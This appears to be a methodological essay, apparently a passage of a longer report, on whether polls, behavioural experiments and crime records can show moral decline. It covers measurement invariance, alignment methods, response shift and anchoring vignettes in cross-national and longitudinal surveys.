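Against Professional Philosophy's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Moral Decline* argues that stable ratings of the present do not logically imply that morals have not declined. People in a quiet city might truthfully report that their neighbours are as decent as ever while morals decline elsewhere in the country. This is correct, but Mastroianni and Gilbert present the ratings as evidence rather than proof. Their samples were nationally representative, so if morals were declining across much of the country, a good part of the sample would live where it was happening. The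 essay is right that the argument also needs the premise that people judge the present by roughly the same standards from one decade to the next.

That premise fails if standards shift. Someone who expects little honesty may call modestly honest people "honest". Mastroianni and Gilbert compare this to Los Angeles residents calling traffic heavy in both 1942 and 2022, which would not show that traffic had stayed the same. They answer that most of their items concern specific acts or events, such as being mugged or letting a stranger go first, and that words like "stranger" and "line" have hardly changed in meaning. This is a good answer for those items, but not for questions about whether people are helpful or can be trusted. How similarly respondents in different decades understand a question is a large problem of its own.

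Timing is a more serious difficulty. According to Astral Codex Ten, only one of the American survey series on the present goes back to the 1960s and three more to the 1970s, while most cover roughly 2000 to 2015. People who say that life was more decent in their childhood usually have a longer period in mind. In the oldest series, 34% of people in the 1960s said they were afraid to walk alone at night near their homes, and 37% said so recently, although the recorded rate of violent crime is now about 2.5 times as high. People may have moved to safer suburbs, or fear may have little to do with crime. Either way, the answers are a poor guide to how often people attack each other.

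Another objection is that the items cover too little of morality. Astral Codex Ten found none about sex, marriage, child-rearing, drugs, loyalty, patriotism, hard work or religion. In the terms of Moral Foundations Theory, the items deal almost entirely with care and fairness and leave out loyalty, authority and purity. Mastroianni replies that the researchers deliberately kept to matters on which almost everyone agrees, and that when pollsters ask for examples of moral decline, people most often mention disrespect and lying rather than chastity. This reply is fair, but it means the paper shows at most that everyday kindness and honesty have been stable. Someone who mourns the loss of religious observance could accept that and still believe that morality has declined.

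Astral Codex Ten proposes that people learn the moral standards of their youth and then see society move away from them. People born in 1940 and in 1980 would both be right to see decline, each by the standards of the time they were born. The blog found support in the original birth-year study, where participants rated morality slightly lower for 40 years before their birth than for 20 years before, as if it peaked around the year they were born. The replication removes most of that support, since its larger sample showed no such difference. The participants were also rating kindness and honesty, which nobody thinks lost their value between 1940 and 1980. But the proposal may well explain answers to questions about "moral values" in general, which respondents can interpret however they like.

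The evidence is also mostly American. All of the original experiments used American participants, and the replications appear to have done the same. The 33 foreign samples help, though Mastroianni and Gilbert didn't require them to be representative.

If people report decline about equally often whether or not it is happening, their reports are no evidence either way. In the language of probability, the ratio

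P(people say "worse" | conduct is getting worse) / P(people say "worse" | conduct is not getting worse)

is close to 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 should leave everyone's opinion where it was. Beauchamp goes further and argues that the burden of proof now falls on whoever asserts decline. That would follow if there were independent grounds for thinking that decline is rare. A smoke alarm that rings all day tells the occupants nothing about whether there is a fire, and it certainly doesn't tell them that there isn't one.

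Beauchamp's example of real decline is the introduction of chattel slavery in colonial North America. A survey asking settlers whether they had been treated with respect yesterday would probably have missed this decline, because enslaved people would not have been in the sample.

### Gallup's question as a test case

Gallup (2026) gives the results for every year since 2002 of two survey questions about the nation's morals. Respondents rate the overall state of moral values in the country as excellent, good, only fair or poor, and say whether it is getting better or worse.

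Between 2002 and 2025, an average of 74% of respondents said each May that moral values were getting worse. The share rating them "poor" was 40% in both 2002 and 2020, and 44% in 2025. If values had deteriorated for 23 years, that share should have risen much more. Mastroianni uses a Gallup series of this kind to illustrate the illusion of moral decline, because people give values much the same rating every year while saying they are getting worse.

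In May 2026, however, "poor" rose 12 points in one year to a record 56%, a change too large to be sampling noise, and "getting worse" rose from 66% to 80%. It is more plausible that the question doesn't measure conduct than that morals collapsed within a year, so the earlier stability shouldn't be treated as evidence that morals were stable either.

The party figures support this. Republicans and Democrats live in the same country, and if both were reporting how Americans behave, their answers should move roughly together. As Gallup reports, they often move in opposite directions:

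| Share rating moral values "poor" (%) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 73 | 37 | 54 |
| Democrats | 28 | 48 | 59 |
| All adults | 49 | 44 | 56 |

Between 2024 and 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, the Republican figure fell by 36 points and the Democratic figure rose by 20, while the national figure moved by only 5. Large partisan swings can therefore cancel out, so a stable national average does not necessarily mean that respondents are tracking something stable.

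Answers to the question about direction swing even more. The share of Republicans saying "getting worse" fell from 97% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, then rose to 67% in 2026. Each party group probably contains about 300 people, which would put the margin of error for a change between two years at about 10 points, so the 58-point fall and the 28-point rise are both real changes of opinion.

This perception is not new. In May 2004, 77% of adults said that moral values were getting worse. The figure fell to 64% in late November, shortly after George W. Bush won re-election, and was back at 77% by the following May.

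Loyalty to the party in power can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans became much gloomier between 2025 and 2026, while Trump was still president. Some respondents may reasonably count politicians' conduct as part of the country's moral state, in which case the question partly measures how people judge their leaders. It also seems to measure general satisfaction with the country. A researcher who wants to know whether Americans treat each other worse needs a different question.

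Other divisions in the 2026 poll were small by comparison. Among adults under 35, 81% answered "getting worse", as did 77% of those aged 55 and over, which fits the finding that young people perceive decline as readily as older people. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 20 points.

### Other people's morals in 25 countries

In March 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* compared how adults in 25 countries rate the morality and ethics of their fellow citizens. The United States was the only country where more people answered "bad" (53%) than "good" (47%). Global News reported that in Canada, 92% said "good" and 7% said "bad".

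If these ratings tracked conduct, Americans would have to behave far worse than people in neighbouring countries. Pew considered whether Americans are stricter judges and found that on most of nine behaviours, from drinking to divorce, American opinion fell somewhere in the middle of the 25 countries. Politics also appears to affect the ratings. About 60% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic rated their fellow Americans as bad, compared with 46% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. In more than half of the countries, people who didn't support the governing party were especially likely to rate their fellow citizens as bad.

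Pew had never asked the question before, so the result can't show a trend. The low rating is equally compatible with decline and with improvement from an even lower rating, though a headline about how bad Americans think they are is easy to read as news of decline.

Answers to polls about manners depend heavily on the question. An AP-NORC poll reported in *New survey shows Americans believe civility is on the decline* (2016) found that 74% thought manners had deteriorated over several decades. Marist Poll's *Respect & Courtesy in the U.S.* (2025) found that 75% thought rude and selfish behaviour had increased in recent years. But Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder* asked about changes in public behaviour since before the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that only 47% thought people had become ruder, while 44% saw no real difference. Because these polls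 used different wording and covered different periods, an automated system that treated their headline results as one series would record a large change in manners that no poll had found.

YouGov found that 74% of respondents think public behaviour has worsened in ten years, while 14% say their own manners have. This gap resembles the contrast between strangers and acquaintances in Mastroianni and Gilbert's experiment. Both figures could be accurate, however, so the gap doesn't prove that the perceived decline is an illusion. If the 14% are telling the truth and everyone else has stayed the same, a person who encounters 20 strangers a day has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one who has become ruder. Nearly everyone could then correctly notice a worsening that few people had caused. The gap shows that perceptions of the public are a poor estimate of how many people have changed, but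 public life may still have become less pleasant.

### Games, wallets and crime records

Checking beliefs about conduct requires records of how people behaved, and only a few records of everyday behaviour go back far enough. The longest comes from laboratory games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two strangers each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, both get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player earns more by defecting, so cooperating means giving up money to benefit a stranger.

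Mingliang Yuan and colleagues combined American experiments of this kind conducted between 1956 and 2017, 511 in all according to Harvard Gazette (2023). Cooperation rose over that period, by about 10 percentage points according to Mastroianni, although the Gazette reports that the researchers had expected it to fall. Mastroianni and Gilbert described the game to other participants and offered them a bonus for guessing the change correctly. The average guess was a fall of 10 points, which was wrong by about 20 points. This is the clearest case in which people's beliefs about moral change can be compared with a record of behaviour.

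Still, the rise in cooperation was among people who volunteered for experiments. Many of them were presumably students, and American student bodies changed a great deal over those sixty years. The stakes are usually small and the situation is artificial, as Mastroianni admits. People may cooperate with an anonymous partner in a laboratory and still cheat on their taxes. The result makes it less likely that people have become more selfish in general, but it does not rule this out.

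Lost-wallet experiments come closer to ordinary life. In the largest, *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries, saying that they had found them in the street. Each wallet contained business cards with the owner's email address. About 40% of employees wrote to the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51% did when it held the equivalent of about $13. The employees didn't know they were being studied, so they had no reason to try to impress a researcher.

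The wallet return rate also varies for reasons other than honesty. An honest receptionist who puts the wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner to come back counts as not having returned it, so a country where people rarely use email for such things will look less honest than it is. One round of an experiment also can't show a trend. Researchers would need to hand in about 1,600 wallets in each round, all in the same kinds of places, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points from a return rate of 50%. A national statistics office could afford that, but it would not be trivial.

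Crime records cover whole populations and go back a long way, but they count only what victims report and police write down:

recorded crimes = crimes committed × share reported × share recorded

If the share of assaults that victims report rises from 40% to 50% and nothing else changes, recorded assaults rise by 25%. A society that takes domestic violence more seriously can therefore look more violent in its statistics. Increased reporting may also explain part of the rise in recorded violence since the 1960s that Astral Codex Ten compares with the polls. Murder is harder to hide, but it is rare, and better emergency medicine saves some victims who would otherwise have died, so those attacks count as assaults instead of murders.

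Crime rates also depend on punishment. Astral Codex Ten notes that the American incarceration rate is three to four times that of the 1960s. People in prison have little opportunity to rob strangers, so crime can fall without anyone becoming more honest. The trend also depends on the starting year. The blog acknowledges that there is less violent crime than in 1990 and less homicide than in 1900, the opposite of the comparison with the 1960s.

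### Choosing a yardstick

An automated measure of moral decline, such as an index computed from millions of social media posts, needs to be checked against another measure. The options differ in what they measure and how often researchers have repeated them.

| Candidate | What it observes | Record over time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup's moral values questions | Beliefs about the country | Every year since 2002 | Swings with politics |
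| Pew's rating of compatriots | Beliefs about fellow citizens | One round | No trend, and politics matters |
| Survey questions about specific acts | Respondents' own reports of recent events | Mostly since about 2000 | People may misremember or flatter themselves |
| Cooperation games | Choices that cost money | 1956 to 2017 | Volunteers in an artificial setting |
| Lost wallets | Honesty when unobserved | One large round | Depends on local habits such as email |
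| Police records | Reported offences | Many decades | Reporting, recording and imprisonment change |

Questions about specific acts are probably the best measure available now. They are cheap, pollsters already repeat them in large national samples, and if people flatter themselves to the same degree each year, that bias cancels out in comparisons between years. People asked whether they have been mugged or insulted also have less reason to hide the misconduct, because it is someone else's. Repeated wallet experiments would measure honesty better if someone funded them. Cooperation games are a useful additional check. Murder figures are the most trustworthy of the police records, though they cover only a tiny part of morality.

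Gallup's questions can still help check an index of conduct. If the index closely follows the share of respondents who say moral values are "getting worse," and especially if it jumps when the presidency changes hands, it is probably measuring political mood.

A yearly measure gives only about 20 points of comparison since 2000, and two series that both drift slowly in one direction will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Comparing an index with wallet returns in 40 countries avoids the problem of drift, though with 40 countries a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. Even a significant correlation would only support using the index to compare countries, because an index could reflect lasting differences in honesty between Norway and Morocco and still miss changes in honesty within either country.

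## Comparing answers across countries and decades

Americans describe each other about as favourably as they did decades ago. This is evidence of stable conduct only if "helpful" and "honest" meant much the same to respondents throughout. Comparisons between countries need the same assumption, and translation complicates them further. A survey has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying value give the same answers on average, whatever their country or decade. Researchers can test for this, up to a point, with a simple model of what determines a person's answer.

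### A model of a survey answer

For one question, the reflective model is

x = τ + λη + ε

where x is the recorded answer, say on a scale from 1 to 10, η (eta) is the person's real position on the construct, such as concern about honesty, and ε is random error. The loading λ (lambda) is the number of points by which the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the average answer of people whose η is zero, so it reflects how readily a group chooses high numbers on this question for reasons unrelated to honesty. Each question has its own τ and λ.

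Suppose people in two countries care equally about honesty, with an average η of 5, and rate how wrong it is to keep a lost wallet. In both countries λ is 0.8. In the first, τ is 2, so the average answer is 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. In the second, the translator chose a verb closer to "steal" than to "keep", which raises τ to 3 and the average answer to 7. Someone who compared only the two averages would wrongly conclude that the second country is stricter about honesty.

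Unequal loadings also distort comparisons. If the loading λ is 0.8 in one country and 0.4 in another, the same two-point fall in η lowers the average answer by 1.6 points in the first and 0.8 in the second.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, set out three main levels of invariance, each of which permits more than the one before:

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers may compare |
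| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The above, and every loading λ | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The above, and every intercept τ | Group averages |

A claim of moral decline compares averages from two dates, so it needs scalar invariance between them. To test for it, researchers fit the model with the loadings and intercepts free to differ between groups, then force them to be equal in steps and check how much worse the model fits. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a perfect fit. By convention, a drop of more than about 0.01 at any step means invariance has failed. Some methodologists accept partial invariance, in which as few as two questions have equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues write that scalar invariance rarely holds,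 and an earlier review they cite found that only a small share of comparative studies had tested for it.

The test has a blind spot, because it works by comparing questions with one another. If the wallet question has an unusually high intercept in one country and the questions about lying and cheating do not, the wallet question stands out. But suppose that something raises every intercept in proportion to its loading, by an amount λc. Then

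(τ + λc) + λη = τ + λ(η + c)

People whose answers all share a bias can give the same answers as unbiased people who care more about honesty, so no statistical test of those answers can tell the two groups apart. A single question, such as Gallup's on the state of moral values, can't be tested this way because there is no other question to compare it with.

Researchers can also ask people what they took a question to mean. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study in which Dorothée Behr and others asked 3,695 people in six countries about the right to civil disobedience, and then asked what the term meant to them. Respondents in Canada and the United States associated it with violence, while those in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not. A lower rating in the United States could therefore reflect disapproval of violence rather than of peaceful protest.

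### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 27 countries

Moral Foundations Theory has its own survey, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). Respondents rate how relevant different considerations are to their moral judgements and how much they agree with moral statements. The theory's proponents hold that its five foundations, from care to purity, are features of human nature. If so, answers should sort into the same five groups everywhere. The main early evidence that they do came from English-speaking volunteers on a website, 80% of them American.

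Two psychologists at the University of Oregon tested the idea on students in 27 countries, with samples of 139 to 411 people. They used the short version of the questionnaire, which has 20 questions, four for each foundation. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so that if the model failed in one set, they could revise it and test the revision on the next.

In the first set, which included the United States, Germany, India and Kenya, the five-factor model failed in all nine countries. Each time, at least two foundations had an estimated correlation above 1, which is impossible. This usually happens when a model has more separate factors than the answers support. The psychologists then pooled the nine samples and looked for the solution closest to the theory, but only 10 of the 20 questions loaded most strongly on their intended foundation. For example, a question about unnatural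 acts belongs to purity in the theory, but it grouped mainly with questions about children's respect and sex roles, which belong to authority.

A revised model based on the pooled results ran in six of the nine countries in the second set and two of the nine in the third. In the six countries from the second set, the comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.87 with all parameters free, 0.82 with equal loadings and 0.62 with equal intercepts, all below the usual benchmark of 0.95. Differences between these countries in average "purity" or "loyalty" scores would therefore have no clear meaning.

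The short form, the fixed order of the questions and the modest samples may all have contributed to the failure. But two other questionnaires in the same student survey passed similar tests more easily, so the data are unlikely to be the whole problem. An international team developed one of them from the start, whereas the MFQ began in the West.

Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, in 2023, using data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality, the idea that people should receive the same, and proportionality, the idea that people should receive what they deserve, which brought the number of foundations to six. They also replaced the two question formats with one, in which respondents say how well each of 36 statements describes them. The split makes sense, since a person who wants equal pay for everyone and a person who wants higher pay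 for hard work both care about fairness but would disagree about most wage policies. However, it makes moral change harder to track, because a fairness score from the old questionnaire and an equality score from the new one do not belong in the same series.

### Approximate invariance and alignment

Atari and colleagues checked the MFQ-2 with the alignment method, one of several techniques for cases where exact invariance fails.

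Exact invariance requires loadings and intercepts to be the same in every group. Under approximate invariance, researchers tolerate small differences. In the Bayesian version, they assume in advance that the differences follow a normal distribution around zero with a small variance, such as 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When some are large, the method pulls them towards the average and distorts the other estimates.

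*Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* applies this method to a questionnaire about whether good and evil are real forces in the world. Exact scalar invariance failed among the 3,202 students. The researchers then allowed small differences between groups, with larger ones for some intercepts, and concluded that they could compare averages across all 28 groups. The choice of model made little practical difference, because the averages from the rejected exact model correlated 0.99 with those from the accepted one.

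However, the researchers had first dropped three reverse-worded questions, such as one stating that nothing is really good or evil, because the model would not run properly with them. For all five remaining questions, agreeing means believing in good and evil. If people in some countries tend to agree with any statement, all five answers rise together, which is very close to the shared bias that an invariance test cannot detect. The researchers acknowledge that the scores probably include some of this tendency.

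The alignment method suits cases where most questions work the same way in every country and a few work very differently. Researchers begin with the configural model, which lets every loading and intercept differ between countries. This leaves the national averages undetermined, because higher intercepts can always produce the same answers as a higher η, as in the equation above. Software then finds the averages that make the loadings and intercepts agree across countries for as many questions as possible, while allowing large differences on a few.

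Suppose people in country B score higher than people in country A by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 points on five questions whose loadings are all 1. B's true average could be 1.4 points higher, with four questions biased by 0.4 points and the fifth by 1.6. It could also be 1 point higher, with only the fifth question biased, by 2 points. The alignment method picks the explanation with the smaller total penalty, and the penalty for each question grows roughly with the square root of its bias. The total is 4√0.4 + √1.6, or about 3.8, for the first explanation and √2, or about 1.4, for the second. The software therefore reports a difference of 1 point, whereas a simple average of the five questions would give 1.4.

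This is a reasonable assumption if bias is rare. But if A and B have the same true average, and a poor translation has biased four questions by 1 point and the fifth by 3, the software will report a difference of 1. Leitgöb and colleagues offer a rule of thumb: alignment works when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. They add that it can work when half of them differ, as long as the true pattern of bias is also the simplest one that fits the data.

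### The dispute over emancipative values

Some researchers think failing an invariance test matters much less than this literature suggests. The dispute has centred on the World Values Survey's index of emancipative values. Sokolov found that answers to the index's questions correlate differently in different parts of the world. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, had already objected that scholars who judge measures mainly by their internal coherence reject ones with strong "external linkages" to the things they ought to predict.

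Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, developed this into two claims. The first is that much non-invariance is an arithmetic artefact of scales with a fixed top and bottom. In an invented country where 50% of people accept divorce and 5% accept abortion, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed 0.23, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. In a country where 50% accept each, it can reach 1. Even if the questions mean exactly the same in both countries, the different averages make the correlations differ, and an ordinary invariance test will fail.

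Their second claim is that this kind of non-invariance does no harm. They report that multi-item measures still related to other variables as theory predicts despite it, and they would judge comparability by those relations.

Meuleman and colleagues answer the first claim with factor models designed for ordered categories, which treat a yes or no as showing only whether a continuous attitude has passed a threshold. Applied to the invented country, such a model would correctly estimate a near-perfect association between the underlying attitudes, despite the observed 0.23. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason to distrust the simplest version of the test, but not to give up testing.

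Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* that correlating national scores with an outside variable already presupposes that the scores are comparable. They agree with Welzel that invariance tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions. But they use simulations, earlier research on response styles and World Values Survey data to argue that bias can also affect the correlations researchers expect to find. For example, suppose true values are unrelated to national wealth, but a habit of choosing high numbers is perfectly correlated with wealth and varies across countries as much as the true values do. The scores will then correlate 0.71 with wealth, and a researcher who expected rich countries to score high will take this as confirmation that the scores are valid.

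In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restate the arithmetic point, offer a mathematical proof of it, and maintain that the standard tests are inconclusive wherever group averages differ widely. They seem right about the standard tests, but their argument doesn't answer the objection that a biased score can have the expected correlations.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, traces invariance testing to concern that tests used to select individuals, such as students and job applicants, might unfairly favour one group. Researchers who compare societies, however, want to study the differences between groups, and a method that treats cultural differences as a nuisance may remove them.

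Kusano and colleagues illustrate this with a questionnaire that other researchers had given in 30 countries, asking whether people consider their society fair. Respondents in Serbia, Lebanon and Greece overwhelmingly said no. Because their answers varied so little, these countries did badly on the invariance test, while countries with more divided opinions, such as Britain and the United States, did well. The alignment method classed 52% of the parameters as non-invariant and shrank the standard deviation of the national scores from 0.70 to 0.14. After alignment, Turkey, Serbia and Greece scored slightly above India, where respondents had described their society as very fair. The raw scores correlated 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good governance, and they did better than the aligned scores on two of the three outside measures.

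This is a convincing example of alignment going wrong, although the method's developers would expect problems when more than half of the parameters differ, as they do here. It's less convincing as a general defence of raw scores. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on the paper, reports a simulation based on the same kind of data. Differences in intercepts generally weakened the correlations between national scores and outside measures, but the effect depended on the direction of the bias. Bias in the same direction as the construct inflated the correlations, and bias in the opposite direction suppressed them. A strong correlation with governance could therefore come from a valid measure or from bias that happens to run in the same direction as the construct.

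Relying on external linkages is even harder for an index of morality. Good governance is an obvious comparison for perceptions of fairness, but there is no agreed outside measure of a country's moral condition, which is why an index is needed.

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested how much the choice of method matters by comparing simple averages of answers to questions about trust with scores from the alignment method. The data came from eleven rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Across countries, the two measures almost always correlated above 0.98. Within single countries over time they usually agreed closely as well, but for political trust the correlation fell to 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. The simple averages also had margins of error that were too narrow. They are probably good enough for ranking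 countries on trust, but anyone studying whether political trust has fallen in Belgium should look at both measures.

The averages show no overall decline in trust in other people or in political institutions between 2002 and 2024. Because trust questions resemble those in anomie scales, this is modest evidence against a general decline across Europe during that period.

### Two surveys of the same country

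Another check is to compare results from different survey programmes in the same country. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines twelve international programmes with national election studies, covering 2.13 million people interviewed in 155 countries since 2013. It places respondents on five scales of political attitudes. One, social liberalism, covers several topics that also appear in arguments about moral decline, including abortion and homosexuality.

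The researchers first had to decide by hand which questions in different surveys measured the same thing. Of 1,378 questions, only 152 appeared in two or more survey programmes, and the comparison depends on those. They also had to establish which way each answer scale ran. Correcting reversed questions changed the results more than any choice of statistical model did. This is a risk for anyone who plans to merge surveys automatically, because a reversed question produces plausible numbers in the wrong direction without causing an error message.

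The survey programmes often placed the same population at different levels. On the scale for social liberalism, where higher scores are more conservative, scores in the eleventh round of the European Social Survey were 0.66 standard deviations higher than in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They were higher in all eight countries that both surveys covered. People over 65 were typically 0.25 standard deviations more conservative than people under 30. A monitor that switched from the World Values Survey to the European Social Survey would therefore show a conservative shift more than twice as large as the typical gap between these age groups.

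The size of these jumps seems to depend on which questions each programme included. In programmes that repeat the same questions, consecutive waves differed by 0.02 to 0.13 on average, while the median difference between waves of different programmes was 0.27. The International Social Survey Programme, which changes its topics, jumped by 0.68 between its 2018 and 2023 waves.

Agreement was also weak on which issues divided each country most. The researchers profiled each country by how widely opinions varied on each scale. When two programmes covered the same country, their profiles correlated at only 0.17 on average. The figure for two waves of the same programme was 0.49, which is still low for a supposedly stable feature of a country. The same issue was the most divisive in both programmes in 41% of cases, against 33% expected by chance. These results concern the spread of opinion, so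 they don't show that national averages are equally unreliable.

In a separate check, Ibrahim and colleagues removed questions that appeared to work differently in particular regions, and the most divisive issue stayed the same in 143 of 154 countries. The results did not hold up as well when the survey programme changed, perhaps because removing individual questions cannot correct for topics that a programme never covers. The study is a snapshot of recent years, and Ibrahim and colleagues say that it can't show whether polarization is rising.

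### When standards change over time

The measurement model for comparing countries also works for decades, with dates in place of groups. Quality-of-life researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what people mean when they rate themselves, and they distinguish three kinds. In recalibration, people change what they count as a high or low number. In reprioritization, they change how much one aspect matters to the whole, as when honesty becomes more important than politeness in judging character. In reconceptualization, their understanding of the subject changes, as when "decency" stops referring to sexual conduct and starts referring to kindness.

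Recalibration changes the intercept τ and reprioritization changes the loading λ. If α is the average of η at each date, the change in the average answer splits into three parts:

change in average answer = Δτ + Δλ × α₂ + λ₁ × Δα

where Δ means the later value minus the earlier one. The first term is recalibration, the second is reprioritization and the third is true change.

In a hypothetical poll, people rate how considerately strangers treat each other. In 1990, τ is 1, λ is 1 and α is 4, so the average rating, τ + λα, is 5. By 2020, strangers have become more considerate and α is 4.3. But people have also become stricter, with τ at 0.4 and λ at 0.9, so the average rating is 0.4 + 0.9 × 4.3 = 4.27. The poll would show a decline of 0.73 even though strangers had become more considerate. Recalibration contributes −0.6 to this change, reprioritization −0.43 and true improvement +0.3.

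With real data, researchers can estimate these quantities only by assuming that at least one question has kept its meaning. Leitgöb and colleagues add that this reference question must represent the construct extremely well. If people have become stricter about the reference question too, part of the recalibration will look like true change. For morality, it's hard to be sure that any question is unaffected.

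Changing how people take a survey can have a similar effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the tenth round of the European Social Survey replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Bratt found that reported trust dropped sharply in those countries, then recovered in the next round when interviewers returned. There was no such drop in countries that kept their interviewers. People probably present themselves as more trusting when speaking to an interviewer. But the countries were not randomly assigned to a survey method, so differences in how they experienced the pandemic may also have contributed.

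The invariance test did not detect the problem. The share of non-invariant parameters for trust in other people was 6.9% in the affected round, lower than in the round before (7.6%) or after (11.4%). This is to be expected, because the test cannot distinguish a real loss of trust from an effect that lowers the answers to all the trust questions by similar amounts, as the absence of an interviewer may do.

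Survey organisations can guard against this by running the old and new methods side by side for one round and randomly assigning people to them. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points, they could estimate the effect of the switch to within about 0.18 points. That uncertainty would carry over to every later comparison with the old series. The same precaution makes sense when the answer scale changes, since Leitgöb and colleagues review experiments in which varying the number of answer options (5, 7 or 11) broke both metric and scalar invariance.

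Cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones take their place, can change the average answer to a survey question even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that people born before 1960 rate the acceptability of divorce at 4 on average and everyone born later rates it at 7. As the older group shrinks from 60% of adults to 30%, the national average rises from 5.2 to 6.1. If the ratings reflect a real difference in attitude, the population's moral views have changed. But if the two generations have the same attitude and only use the scale differently, the average rises by the same 0.9 points without any change in values.

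To separate these cases, researchers need several questions, so that they can test whether the questions measure the same thing in each generation. Ideally, they also need a panel of people who answer repeatedly. Most long-running polls draw a new sample each time, so researchers can use them to compare birth cohorts but not to track how individuals change their views.

### Widening concepts of harm

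The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that several of psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, have widened, a change he calls concept creep. Concepts can spread outwards to new kinds of behaviour, as when "bullying" comes to include conduct online or among adults at work. They can also spread downwards to milder cases, as when a single cutting remark counts as bullying, though only repeated intimidation did before. Much of the evidence for concept creep is about how professionals and writers use these terms, including trends in word frequency, so it doesn't by itself show that ordinary respondents have changed how they answer polls.

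Experiments published in 2018 by David Levari and colleagues suggest one way such widening could happen. Participants looked at a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some participants, the researchers gradually reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered money for consistent judgements. Similar shifts occurred when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

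A society that becomes gentler may report as much cruelty as before if people start to count milder acts as cruel. Suppose the severity of everyday insults follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and people call an insult abusive if its severity is more than 1 above the starting average. At first, 16% of insults qualify. If the average severity then falls by 0.5 and the threshold falls by 0.6, 18% qualify, even though insults have become milder.

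An experiment lasting less than an hour can't establish that anything similar happens to a population over thirty years. Legal reform, activism and better knowledge of psychological injury could all widen a concept without any fall in the number of harmful acts. Some widening is also justified. When people began to recognise rape within marriage as rape, reported rates could rise because the old definition had left out real victims. Whether a wider concept is an improvement is a question about standards, but a trend estimator has to allow for the widening either way.

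### Anchoring vignettes

One partial remedy is to have respondents rate both their own situation and a few short descriptions that are the same for everyone. Gary King and colleagues introduced these descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, to survey research in 2004. In their best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked respondents to rate descriptions of people with different amounts of political influence on the same scale. Chinese respondents rated these people higher too, and after the researchers adjusted for this, Mexico ranked above China.

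In the simplest version of the method, the researcher discards the raw self-rating and keeps only its position among the respondent's ratings of the vignettes. Suppose a survey describes three neighbourhoods, ranging from one where people ignore a fallen pedestrian to one where several rush to help. If a respondent rates them z₁ < z₂ < z₃, the self-rating y has seven possible positions: below z₁, equal to z₁, between z₁ and z₂, and so on up to above z₃.

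| | Own neighbourhood | Least helpful vignette | Middle vignette | Most helpful vignette | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical respondent, 1990 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Typical respondent, 2020 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 of 7 |

The raw rating fell by a point because respondents used the scale more strictly. In both years, the typical respondent placed their own neighbourhood between the middle description and the most helpful one.

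The vignette method depends on two assumptions. Respondents must use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the vignettes, which fails if people judge their own street more leniently than others. They must also understand each vignette in the same way in every country and year. A neighbour who corrects other people's children might have seemed helpful in 1960 and interfering in 2020. Researchers also can't use vignettes to interpret old surveys that didn't include them, so the method can't be used to establish what Americans meant by "honest" in 1970.

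Vignettes suit questions about conduct better than questions about values. When someone rates how considerate their neighbours are, their ratings of the vignettes show how they use the scale. When someone rates how wrong it is to lie to an employer, their judgement of a fixed description is already what the survey is meant to measure. If respondents in 2040 condemn the same lie more harshly than respondents in 2026, they may be using the scale differently or they may care more about honesty, and another vignette about lying would leave the same ambiguity.

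## Scales of anomie

Anomie scales consist mostly of statements about what other people are like, so the answers can shift between countries and decades for all the reasons just described. Since the 1890s, sociologists and psychologists have also used "anomie" for four different things: a condition of the economy, a condition of a culture, a state of mind, and an opinion about society. A measure of one is not necessarily a measure of the others.

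### From a state of society to a state of mind

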